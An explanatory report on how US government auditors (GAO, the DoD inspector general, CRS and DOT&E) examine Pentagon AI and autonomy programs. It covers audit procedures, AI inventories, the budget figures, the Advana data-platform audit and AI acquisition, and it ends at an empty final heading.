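# What government auditors have found in Pentagon AI and autonomy programs

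## Who audits the Pentagon's AI and how an audit works

The US Defense Department uses artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in surveillance video, predict equipment failures and match people to jobs, and it is building AI into weapons. Congress authorizes and funds this work, and since about 2020 three bodies have examined it on Congress's behalf. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's own audit agency. The Defense Department's inspector general (the DoD inspector general) is a watchdog inside the department who reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes background analysis for members of Congress and does not audit. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) also oversees realistic testing of weapons and reports on it to Congress. The department now uses "Department of War" as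 a secondary name, which appears on some of the documents below.

### What the auditors are looking at

Several offices have run the Pentagon's AI work. In 2017 the department started Project Maven, its flagship AI project, which uses software to detect and label objects in imagery and video. Commands use it to find those objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center followed in 2018. In December 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, an abbreviation also used for the officer's organization). The new office took over in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the office absorbed the Joint AI Center, the Defense Digital Service and parts of the chief data officer's organization.

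The CDAO at first reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. In August 2025 the department moved the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which added a layer between it and the Deputy Secretary. In January 2026 the Secretary issued a strategy that calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines for AI development and requires the department to measure new tools by their effect on the mission. The strategy also redefined Responsible AI, the department's term for making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy.

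GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in October 2026, describes how the Pentagon divides its AI work. The CDAO writes guidance for the whole department, and the military services and defense agencies, called components, carry it out with their own people and money. One 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort spread over many offices. An auditor checking whether the Pentagon follows its own AI policy therefore has to ask the CDAO what the policy is and the components what they did. By February 2026 the department was reporting 378 AI use cases, or specific applications of AI, so an audit team is unlikely to visit them all.

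### Whom each body answers to and what it may see

GAO, founded in 1921, is led by the Comptroller General, who may evaluate a federal program on GAO's own initiative and must do so when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires agencies to give the Comptroller General any information the job requires about their duties, activities, organization and finances. *Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019) lists classified and proprietary material, drafts and records of internal deliberation among the things GAO may see and copy, including much that the public could not get through a freedom-of-information request.

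If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to answer. If the agency still does not produce the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the budget director, the Attorney General and Congress, wait another 20 days, and sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish disobedience of its order as contempt. GAO cannot sue over records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. It also cannot sue if the President or the budget director personally certifies that releasing a deliberative or law-enforcement record would substantially impair the government's operations. Maven began as a tool for reading surveillance imagery, so the intelligence exception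 could plausibly cover some military AI.

GAO has less access to private companies. The Comptroller General may subpoena a record from someone outside the government only if a law or that person's own agreement already gives GAO access to it. Private firms build much of the AI that the Pentagon buys, so what an auditor can see of a commercial model will often depend on the department's contract.

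GAO posts most of its reports online. The audited agency, not GAO, decides what to withhold from the public by reviewing each draft that draws on classified or sensitive material. Only readers with a clearance and a need to know can see a classified report, and the public generally gets just the title. GAO cannot order anyone to act on a finding. The agency must tell GAO and Congress in writing what it has done or plans to do, and after that any pressure to act has to come from Congress.

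The DoD inspector general is closer to the programs than GAO, but its audits are easier to stop. Serving members of the armed forces cannot hold the post. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors general have timely access to all of their department's records on its programs unless a statute expressly names the inspector general and limits that access. The DoD inspector general can also subpoena documents and witnesses outside the federal government. However, under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Secretary of Defense may forbid the inspector general to begin or finish an audit that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must then tell the congressional committees within 30 days, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give them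 reasons. An audit of AI that helps choose targets could easily need such information. Like GAO, the inspector general may not publish what the law keeps secret and cannot make the department carry out a recommendation.

CRS, a part of the Library of Congress, answers only to Congress. Its June 2026 brief on AI and the size of the armed forces is typical. The analysts reviewed the department's strategies, its budget request and the relevant statutes, reported finding no department statement that it intends to shrink the force because of AI, and closed with questions that members might ask officials. The department does not have to respond to such a brief, and nobody tracks whether it does.

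DOT&E oversees tests and does not audit in the strict sense. Congress created the position in 1983, and the President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, according to DOT&E. The director has access to all records and data in the department and may send observers to operational tests, in which troops use a system under realistic conditions, and to the preparations for them. The services must report the results promptly. Under the U.S. Code, the director may only advise on developmental testing, the earlier trials that engineers run while building a system. The law also makes the director and staff independent of the officials in charge of buying and developing weapons, including the under secretary for research and engineering, who now oversees the CDAO. The office reports on its work every year, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March 2026, signed by an official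 performing the director's duties. The director can tell the Secretary and Congress that a weapon does not work, but other officials decide whether to buy it.

### The steps of a GAO audit

The October 2026 review of Responsible AI began in 2024 with a provision in a Senate report accompanying a bill for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law through which Congress sets defense policy. Many Pentagon reviews start this way, and others start with a letter from a committee. GAO then notifies the department of the subject, the source of the request, the main questions and the places it expects to visit.

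The next step is an entrance conference, which the department should schedule within 14 days of GAO's request. There the auditors present their research questions and identify the data, people and any security clearances they need. The questions set the audit's scope. In the Responsible AI review, they covered the department's guidance, how it put that guidance into practice and how it oversaw the result, but not how well any particular model worked.

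During fieldwork, the auditors collect documents, interview officials and visit sites. After finishing their analysis, they hold an exit conference to check that their facts are current, correct and complete. They may discuss possible recommendations there but do not provide them in writing.

The department then receives a draft and usually has 7 to 30 days to comment, during which it also does its security review. GAO expects a single position from the whole department, with reasons for any disagreement. Officials typically write that they concur, partially concur or do not concur with each recommendation. The department cannot veto a finding, and if its comments don't arrive in time, GAO may publish without them. Otherwise GAO normally prints the department's letter in an appendix and, where the two sides differ, states its own view in the report.

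Some reviews take a lighter form. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined staff cuts at DOT&E, as another Senate report had requested. The auditors briefed committee staff in May 2026 and sent the briefing with a short letter on June 30.

After GAO publishes a report, the department has 180 days to send Congress and GAO a statement of the actions it has taken or plans to take. The limit was 60 days until a change in the law that GAO recorded in January 2019. GAO lists every unclassified, non-sensitive recommendation in a public database and keeps it open until the agency carries it out or does something equivalent, or until events make it irrelevant.

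After a 2022 review of the department's AI strategies, the CDAO issued guidance in March 2024 that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed updating. GAO judged that this met the intent of its recommendation. That judgment was about the written process and did not establish that the yearly check produces better strategy. GAO also recommended a timeline for defining the department's AI workforce. The department partially concurred and sent a plan in August 2024, but in September 2025 GAO recorded that it had heard nothing more and left the recommendation open. If the department does not act, GAO can ask Congress to step in. In October 2026, it suggested that lawmakers consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier AI recommendations.

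### How an inspector general's evaluation differs

The DoD inspector general chooses its own subjects without needing a request from Congress, though the Secretary has the power to stop a project. The office announces each project in a short memo to the officials concerned. *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo from the DoW Office of Inspector General, announced a new evaluation of AI recommendations on June 29, 2026. The office must also monitor how the department responds to GAO's audits, so the inspector general and GAO can use each other's findings.

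The labels for recommendations differ too. The DoD inspector general's redacted evaluation of how well the CDAO governs and acquires AI listed one recommendation to the CDAO as already closed and another as "resolved". "Closed" means the inspector general has verified the action. "Resolved" means only that managers have agreed to act or have proposed something that would deal with the problem. By law, the department must decide what to do about an inspector general's audit recommendations within six months and finish within twelve. If it misses the second deadline, the inspector general must list the unfinished item in each half-yearly report to Congress until the work is done.

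### The yardstick: GAO's accountability framework

GAO wrote its own criteria for auditing AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which it addresses to managers as well as auditors. Its staff convened 23 experts in September 2020, held 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. They counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important, and then asked the experts to check the draft. The final version has 31 practices in four parts, each with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor.

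| Part | Some of the questions | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (9 practices) | Does the system have clear goals? Who is responsible for it? How much risk will the agency accept? | Collects strategies, organization charts and risk plans; interviews managers, lawyers and users |
| Data (8) | Where did the training data come from? Are they accurate and complete, and do they resemble the conditions in which the system will work? | Examines samples of the data and runs statistical checks on them |
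| Performance (9) | Why did the agency choose these metrics? Has it tested for errors and hostile inputs? How closely do people supervise the system? | Reads test plans and results; runs test cases through the model to see whether the results repeat |
| Monitoring (5) | How far may the system drift before someone steps in? When should the agency retire it, or extend it to new uses? | Reads monitoring plans and logs of changes; interviews developers and program managers |

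Drift, in the last row, comes in two kinds. The incoming data may stop resembling the model's training data, or the relationship between the inputs and the model's predictions may change. Either can degrade a system that passed its tests. A target recognizer trained on desert imagery and then used in a forest, for example, would encounter the first kind.

The framework gives auditors questions to ask, but GAO says it sets no exact criteria or level of acceptable performance, because these depend on how the AI is used. GAO also says it offers no specific criteria for cybersecurity or privacy risks. An auditor can therefore use the framework to report that a program never set an accuracy threshold, but needs another source, such as the program's own requirements, to argue that a threshold is too low for a weapon.

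It also requires access that auditors may not get. GAO warns that an AI system can be a "black box" either because the software is inherently hard to understand or because the vendor will not reveal how it works, and it advises agencies to include access to data, models and parameters in their contracts. Without that clause, auditors may be unable to run the model tests in the table's third row.

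The framework is also dated, because GAO's literature search for it ended in the summer of 2020, before chatbots and AI agents came into wide use. GAO still uses it. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, is largely about generative AI and presents the same four parts as the practices agencies should follow.

### What counts as evidence

Government auditing standards call for "sufficient, appropriate evidence" to support each finding. GAO sorts evidence into physical (what auditors observe), documentary, testimonial (what people tell them) and analytical (their own calculations). The published work on Pentagon AI rests mainly on documents and interviews. In a study of how agencies buy AI, for instance, officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned from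 AI purchases. Such evidence is strong for establishing whether a policy exists and how officials understand it, but much weaker for establishing whether the AI works.

Auditors also tend to work from cases. For the October 2026 review, GAO examined use cases from selected components, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some independence). A few chosen cases can show that a problem exists and how it arose, but auditors usually cannot use them to estimate how many other use cases share it.

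Auditors rarely test a model themselves, although the 2021 framework provides for it. DOT&E comes closest to seeing systems in use because its observers can attend the services' operational tests. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered DOT&E to drop functions not required by statute and to cut its civilian staff. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that cites GAO's review. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

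## Counting AI projects and what they cost

The Pentagon cannot say how much it spends on AI. Congress funds the department by account and budget line, and a line usually pays for a whole program, such as an aircraft or an intelligence system. If engineers add target-recognition software to a drone, the drone's budget covers it along with the airframe and radios, and nothing on the line marks the software as AI. In a February 2022 report on AI for weapon systems, GAO explained that the budget documents contain too little information to tell what a project's AI is for or how much of the project's cost goes into it. The department was therefore "unable to identify the overall funding directed toward AI". Any total would also depend on how vendors price the AI inside the products they sell.

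Definitions of AI also vary. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defined it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. GAO's weapons report generally used the term only for machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Aircraft maintenance software that diagnoses faults by following rules from mechanics would count as AI under the strategy's definition but not under GAO's. Autonomy and AI overlap but are not the same. A remotely piloted drone may contain very little AI, while a program that drafts staff memos is AI but would not appear in a budget for autonomous systems.

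### The first inventory

In December 2020 Congress told the Defense Department to catalog its AI activities. The Joint AI Center, then the department's lead office for AI, built the list only from machine-readable budget justifications, the documents that explain each budget line to Congress. As of April 2021 it had found 685 projects, which GAO broke down by component.

| Component | Research and development | Procurement | Total |
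|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other organizations | 117 | 8 | 125 |
| All | 602 | 83 | 685 |

The center left out classified projects and projects paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, which cover day-to-day running costs, because it could not read those justifications by machine. The list could therefore include a laboratory experiment but miss an AI tool that had finished development and gone into daily use. As a result, the table's figure of 88 percent for the share of projects in research and development is probably too high. Officials expected to find more projects in the operations accounts but could not estimate how many.

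The list also did not show what each project cost or what kind of capability it was meant to produce. GAO judged the data reliable enough to show how the identified projects were spread across funding types and which had ties to major weapon systems, but it did not treat 685 as the total number of AI projects in the department.

A companion GAO review, published in March 2022, looked at how the department was running the inventory. GAO surveyed organizations across the Pentagon and found that officials meant to fix the gaps in later phases but had no plan with requirements and milestones for doing so. It recommended a roadmap for the inventory and the related budget data, and a timeline and guidance for agreeing on common AI terms. The department agreed with both recommendations, and GAO has since closed them as implemented.

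Officials had promised the roadmap by the end of 2022. GAO eventually accepted instead a plan the department had written for the White House budget office, which had asked how it would capture AI investments following an October 2023 executive order. In September 2023, the CDAO issued a memo aligning the department's data-management terms with an intelligence community lexicon, and officials told GAO they would take their AI terms from a glossary by the government's standards institute. Neither the plan nor the shared terms provide a complete inventory of AI projects.

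The review's seventh recommendation, which asked the department to define who is responsible for what when its organizations work together on AI, is still open. In August 2026 officials estimated they would finish the necessary documents by April 2027, just over five years after GAO asked for them. Until then, the CDAO has to compile department-wide information from components whose roles in that work are not fully defined.

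### From projects to use cases

Officials thought the department's February 2026 count of 378 use cases was too low. It is also lower than the 2021 count of 685 projects, but this does not show a decline, because the department counted budget items in 2021. One use case may draw on several budget items, and one item may pay for several use cases.

Neither unit measures how much people use AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that the department described a nearly nineteenfold increase while fewer than half of its employees had adopted the technology. An inventory could count a general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of thousands of users as a single use case, and do the same for a tool that one office runs once a month.

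Federal law and White House guidance require civilian agencies to report their AI use cases to the Office of Management and Budget, which releases a combined inventory. The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, about double the 1,757 of the year before, according to Government Executive (2026). Use cases at the Pentagon and in the intelligence community are exempt. The Pentagon's 378 would be about a tenth of the civilian total. That is consistent with the officials' suspicion of an undercount but doesn't confirm it, because the Pentagon and the civilian agencies may define a use case differently.

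The exemption limits auditors as well as the public. For a review of generative AI at 12 agencies, GAO could examine the inventories of only 11, because the Defense Department did not have to produce one. In another review, GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal requirements and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It left out the Pentagon because it had recently reported on the department separately. Nobody has compared the Pentagon's list in the same way, and outsiders cannot check whether it includes a particular military use case.

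### Three budget figures that do not make a series

The Pentagon publishes budget figures for AI and autonomy, but each counts something different. The figures were $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026 and $58.5 billion for AI-related investment in the fiscal 2027 request, which Congress had not funded when the figure was published. The last figure is more than thirty times the first, but the two can't be compared to measure growth in AI spending.

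The 2025 figure covers only what the department identified as AI, as do older figures such as the $874 million it requested for fiscal 2022 to support its AI efforts directly. Larger programs also contain AI that isn't labeled, so the true total is probably higher, but how much higher depends on the counting rule. A contractor's analyst who counted whole programs reached $20.9 billion for 2025, more than eleven times the official figure. That method counts a program's full cost as AI spending even if AI is a small part of it, so $20.9 billion is no better as an estimate.

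In 2026, autonomy had its own budget category for the first time. The category covers uncrewed machines, including some that need a human operator throughout, and the software that runs them. It leaves out AI for jobs such as sorting intelligence reports or processing invoices. The $1.8 billion and $13.4 billion figures therefore count different things.

The 2027 figure has the broadest label. In the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the $58.5 billion covers AI together with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services. The Congressional Research Service shortened this to "AI-related investments" in its June 2026 brief, and the command-and-control part dropped out of sight. The department itemized four parts:

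- $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning data centers and other computing infrastructure
- $6.8 billion to build AI into existing platforms, systems and workflows
- $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, and the Joint Fires Network
- $2.2 billion for research on AI techniques and capabilities

These add up to $57.3 billion, so the list doesn't describe about $1.2 billion. The parts for integration and research total $9.0 billion, which is perhaps the closest match to the $1.8 billion for 2025, though that comparison assumes the department defined AI the same way both times.

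Computing infrastructure makes up $46.0 billion, almost four-fifths of the total. All of the infrastructure money depends on reconciliation, a special budget law outside the yearly appropriations process. The Pentagon calls this mandatory funding and describes it as a multi-year investment, so not all of it would be a 2027 cost even if Congress provided it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides it into two procurement amounts, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion, and $12.3 billion for operations and maintenance. The method used for the 2021 inventory would have missed all of the operations and maintenance money.

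Independent analysts can reach a different total for the same project. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives $29.5 billion for the AI arsenal, which matches only the largest of the three lines. The report covers procurement and research money for selected programs and excludes operations and maintenance, so it omits part of the $46.0 billion total. The reconciliation request also contains $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

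### Tracing the request for autonomous warfare

The largest single autonomy request for 2027 is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office the Pentagon created in 2025. The group takes over from Replicator, an earlier push to field large numbers of cheap drones (Breaking Defense, 2026). It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the department asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027 (DefenseScoop, 2026), about 240 times as much.

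Budget documents and news reports contain several figures close to $54 billion, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | Everything requested for the group: $53.6 billion of reconciliation money and $1.0 billion of ordinary yearly funding |
| $53.6 billion | "Drone Dominance", the reconciliation part of the group's request |
| $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the whole department, including $39.2 billion of Drone Dominance |
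| $20.6 billion | Defenses against drones across the whole department, including the other $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance |

The $54.0 billion is therefore a separate total, not a rounded version of the group's budget. It includes $14.8 billion from outside Drone Dominance and leaves out the $14.4 billion the group would spend on counter-drone defenses. Adding the department-wide totals for drones and counter-drone defenses gives $74.6 billion, with no money counted twice.

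The Department of War's briefing slides and its budget overview book use the same figure, $20.6 billion, for different things. The slides, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), list $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance and $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems," for a total of over $74 billion. The overview book uses $20.6 billion for counter-drone work alone, most of which is already included in Drone Dominance. By the book's figures, the money outside Drone Dominance comes to $21.0 billion, close to the slides' $20.6 billion. The slides may have the wrong label, or two different sums may round to the same number. Adding the book's $20.6 billion to the $53.6 billion would count $14.4 billion twice.

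The department divides the $53.6 billion among five purposes:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems and signal demand to industry
- $14.4 billion for counter-drone defenses, with protection for more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of modular containers
- $4.5 billion for the software, interfaces and testing that let autonomous systems work together
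- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and sustainment

Only the $4.5 billion is mainly for autonomy software, but the whole $53.6 billion sits on one line of the research and development budget, under advanced component development and prototypes. The 2021 method could have counted that line as one research project, although its largest part is for buying equipment. Someone looking for the cost of autonomy would need the department's separate description to learn that much of the $53.6 billion pays for containers, interceptors and bases.

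Congress has so far left most of this money out of its regular bills. As of early September 2026, the defense authorization bill passed by the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version and the House Appropriations Committee's spending bill each contained only the $1.0 billion of ordinary funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed $54.6 billion for the group among the largest losses from the request. The bills keep $1.0 billion of that, so the amount left out is $53.6 billion.

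*Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Defense Secretary was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems in mid-October. If Congress provides the money, the department may take a long time to spend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money to contracts and other obligations almost a year after Congress passed the law. The 2027 request is therefore poor evidence of what the Pentagon will spend on autonomy that year.

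### Who steers the technology money

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is best placed to coordinate the Pentagon's technology spending, but it has limited power over that spending. The office now oversees the CDAO and manages technology development across the department. The Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for research, development, test and evaluation in its 2026 budget. GAO examined the office in *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026).

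GAO found that the office was generally using its powers, but that these gave it little influence over the military departments' budgets. The office names critical technology areas and draws up a roadmap for each, and it had 14 roadmaps at the time of the review. Officials told GAO that the office had not issued guidance on what a roadmap should contain or who should help write it. It also had not told the Army, Navy and Air Force how much to invest in each area, so they had no common basis for weighing joint priorities against their own.

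GAO found that the military departments' own science and technology strategies varied in how current they were and how well they matched the department-wide strategy. The Air Force's dated from 2019, four years before the department-wide strategy it was supposed to support.

Part of the weakness comes from the law, which does not let the office certify the military departments' budgets. That power would let it formally judge whether their plans fit the department's priorities. Congress also narrowed the office's role in the NDAA for fiscal 2020, which removed language that gave it authority to set policy on, and supervise, how the department allocates research and engineering resources. GAO suggested that Congress consider granting the certification power. It also made three recommendations to the department, on aligning the strategies, guidance for the roadmaps and investment levels, and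 the department agreed with them.

Certification would give the office a say over the totals, but it would not by itself show how much of each program is AI. The services would have to record that share when they write their budgets. Fuller roadmaps might help, because they would at least give the services a shared list of technologies to budget against.

### The failed financial audits

The accounts behind all these figures are unreliable. On December 18, 2025, auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion on the department's financial statements for the eighth year in a row, according to FedFM's *The FY2025 audit, the FY2028 goal, and the data platform*. A disclaimer means the auditors could not get enough evidence to say whether the statements were right. They also reported 26 material weaknesses, which are control failures serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. The department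 has promised a clean opinion for fiscal 2028.

The DoD Inspector General followed up in May 2026 with a report identifying the organizations that contributed most to each material weakness. Because of the disclaimers of opinion, any figure for AI spending, even one built on a careful definition, would rest on accounting records that the auditors could not verify. The disclaimers do not show that AI money has gone missing, and the auditors do not test AI spending separately. A clean opinion would make the records more trustworthy, but it would not solve the counting problem, because the accounts would still have no entry for AI.

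### The Advana audit

The Pentagon's main remedy for scattered records is a data platform called Advana, short for "Advancing Analytics". A 2017 law required the department to build a common repository for its management data. According to Defense One (2025), the Pentagon's comptroller launched Advana in 2021 as an accounting tool, and within months it had about 20,000 users in 42 organizations and a five-year, $674 million contract with Booz Allen Hamilton to expand and maintain it. In July 2022 the DoD inspector general criticized parts of the military for adopting it too slowly. By May 2025 the platform held about 65.7 petabytes of data from 437 source systems.

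Advana also became part of the department's AI infrastructure. Officials told GAO in January 2023 that they had merged key parts of the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI, into Advana. The CDAO's office, which runs Advana, describes it as a source of AI tools for military and civilian decision makers. Bad data in Advana could therefore distort both spending reports and the output of AI tools.

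The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (May 2026) examined how data gets into the platform. The auditors looked at the 387 systems that supply non-financial data, such as logistics and readiness records, and left out the 50 financial systems, which outside accounting firms already audit. They tested 20 security controls that they considered critical to accurate, complete and timely transfers. For controls that vary by system, they examined three systems in detail.

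The CDAO's office had connected 78 of the 387 systems, or 20 percent, without a data-sharing agreement, the document that sets out who is responsible for the data. The Global Decision Support System, one of the three systems that the auditors examined closely, had been sending data to Advana since November 2021, but the office did not make an agreement for it until October 2024, during the audit. The office had also granted access to 26 of 29 users with special privileges without accurate and complete request forms. It had no checks to confirm that data had arrived complete and correct, and it did not notify the owners of source systems when a transfer failed.

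Officials said they had not thought the federal security standard applied to all the source systems, and that staff turnover and shortages had made the problem worse. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with an October 2023 memo. In it, a senior Pentagon technology official authorized the office to keep using an older edition of the standard for Advana, so the department had at least considered which edition the platform should follow.

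The inspector general concluded that the CDAO had only limited assurance that Advana's data were accurate and complete. The report did not measure how many records were wrong. Staff for senior leaders could name only a few cases in which those leaders routinely used Advana's non-financial data, though some were important, such as decisions about munitions and how long it takes to refill stocks.

The department accepted two of the 12 recommendations. The inspector general classed the other ten as unresolved because the official answering for the CDAO disagreed with them or did not fully address them. It asked for a further response by June 8, 2026. The department was reorganizing the platform at the time. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a January memo, split Advana into three programs. One, the War Data Platform,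 is meant to give AI agents and other applications standardized access to data across the department. Another supports the teams trying to fix the financial audit.

The War Data Platform has since passed an outside review of its financial-reporting controls, which found them well designed and working for the period from November 17, 2025 to June 30, 2026, as MyChesCo's *War Data Platform Clears Audit-Control Review* reported. The result is good for the financial audit, but it does not address the inspector general's findings, which concern the non-financial feeds. An AI agent that plans maintenance or deliveries would depend on those feeds.

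## Writing requirements and buying AI

The Pentagon's control over AI it buys from private companies depends heavily on what its staff put in writing before they pay. Program staff write a requirement, which states what the system must do. Contracting officers turn it into terms that the seller accepts, and testers later check the product against the requirement. A requirement for a truck might be a top speed or a payload, which both sides can measure. Measurable requirements for AI take much more work to write.

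### Why AI is hard to specify

Traditional software follows instructions that programmers wrote, while a machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. In its June 2023 report on how the Pentagon acquires AI, GAO gave the example of a model that finds submarines in video. Trainers show it images labeled as submarines, perhaps from different angles, and check whether it identifies them correctly. Its later accuracy depends on those images and on how closely video from the field resembles them, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of the data.

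Suppose a contract calls for software that detects 95 percent of enemy vehicles. A program that marked every vehicle as an enemy would pass. The buyer could prevent this by also limiting false alarms to 5 percent of all other vehicles, but the share of alerts that were correct would still depend on how many vehicles were hostile. On a battlefield where 500 of 1,000 vehicles belong to the enemy, software that just met both requirements would flag 475 of them and 25 others, so 95 percent of its alerts would be right. On a road where only 10 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, the same software, still meeting the contract, would flag nine or ten of them and about 50 others, so roughly five alerts in six would be wrong.

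A model's accuracy can also drift after the sale, and vendors release new versions at new prices. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, runs a platform called USAi that gives agencies access to several chatbots. GSA officials test the leading models repeatedly, partly to find out whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. If a contract sets accuracy only for the day of delivery, the buyer may have no accuracy requirement to enforce a year later.

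The seller may also own what the buyer needs to check or repair the system, including the training data, the documentation and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its outputs). Under federal purchasing rules, the government's rights in a contractor's technical material depend partly on who paid to develop it. The Pentagon may therefore have broad rights in a model it funded but only a license to use a commercial one. GAO had earlier found that some weapons were less ready for use and cost more to maintain because the department had not acquired the data rights it needed. Without such rights, an AI buyer might be unable to hire another company to retrain the model.

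### The guidance GAO asked for in 2023

The 2023 report found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI, and that the military services had none of their own. GAO defined guidance as official policy, such as directives and instructions. Some informal resources existed, but using them was optional. The CDAO ran an AI marketplace called Tradewind that offered sample questions about data rights, the Defense Innovation Unit had worksheets on ethics, and an Air Force program with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had written a guidebook. An Army official said commands could approach AI purchases as they saw fit, and Marine Corps officials said they looked to the other services for lessons.

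Setting up the CDAO delayed the guidance. The Pentagon's acquisition office had been adapting its software-buying rules for AI, but an official there said the work paused until the new office had a clear plan. The CDAO's staff told GAO that they had no timeline.

To find out what good guidance might contain, GAO asked 13 companies how they buy and manage AI and drew 31 factors from their answers. Several companies wanted proof that a product worked before they committed to it, and two did not always tell the vendor which metrics they would use to judge it. Four put "escrow clauses" in their contracts, which give the buyer the model's source code if the vendor goes bankrupt. One made sure that at least one other vendor could supply any AI it bought. These were the companies' own accounts of what works. Three of the 13 built all their AI themselves, so their experience is less relevant to contracts.

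GAO recommended that the CDAO prioritize department-wide guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions. The department agreed, but this sequence gave the services a reason to wait for the CDAO. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General reported that the CDAO was still working to issue a planned instruction on AI. By May 2025 the CDAO had published an adoption strategy and an implementation plan, and had drafted a decision aid for components. GAO rated its recommendation to the CDAO as partially addressed.

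In early December 2026, GAO's *Information Management*, a web page that tracks open recommendations, listed only those to the three military departments. GAO has therefore probably closed the one to the CDAO, but the page does not show whether the department finished the guidance or GAO stopped pursuing it. All three military departments now give January 2027 as their target date, about three and a half years after the report. The Air Force had earlier promised January 2026. The Army plans to update a roadmap on AI and autonomy, which may not amount to buying guidance, and GAO is still following up on that.

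### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines how agencies bought AI. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, covering 13 purchases, and interviewed the officials responsible.

| Agency | Purchases that GAO studied |
|---|---|
| Defense | Maven (finds possible targets in imagery for people to assess); Cyclops (targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle); Project Linchpin (AI infrastructure and testing services for the Army); NIPRGPT (an Air Force chatbot) |
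| Homeland Security | Alerts about unusual network activity; damage estimates from aerial images; drafting of disaster plans; face matching at airports |
| Veterans Affairs | Support for decisions on benefit claims; seizure detection; a search for signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers |
| GSA | A chatbot for building maintenance; USAi |

GAO found candidates from the civilian agencies in public AI inventories and news reports. The Pentagon is exempt from those inventories, so the auditors and department officials worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The 13 are not a representative sample. Agencies have already retired three of them: the suicide-risk search, the damage estimates and the disaster planner.

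Some purchases began with an agency's own requirement and others with a vendor's offer. GSA, for example, bought software to track building maintenance that came with a chatbot it hadn't requested. Agencies that start from their own needs can write contract terms for AI, but the process can take so long that the technology changes in the meantime. A vendor's offer can bring better tools sooner, but if the contract has no terms for AI, the agency risks unexpected costs and drift. GAO concluded that it was too soon to say which approaches work best.

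The Pentagon also buys AI outside the standard federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed contracts called other transaction agreements, worth up to $200 million each, with four leading AI companies. These agreements appeal to companies that worry about their intellectual property or do not want to set up special accounting for the government. GAO had previously found that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. The department's regular data-rights rules do not cover them, as Pentagon intellectual property specialists told GAO in 2023, so the government's rights depend on what its negotiators obtain.

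Most of the contracts in the study were for a service, in which the vendor keeps supplying the AI and its outputs, rather than for a finished product. GAO found this can often be the better choice because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. The buyer still has to decide what level of service to demand.

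### Six difficulties that the agencies shared

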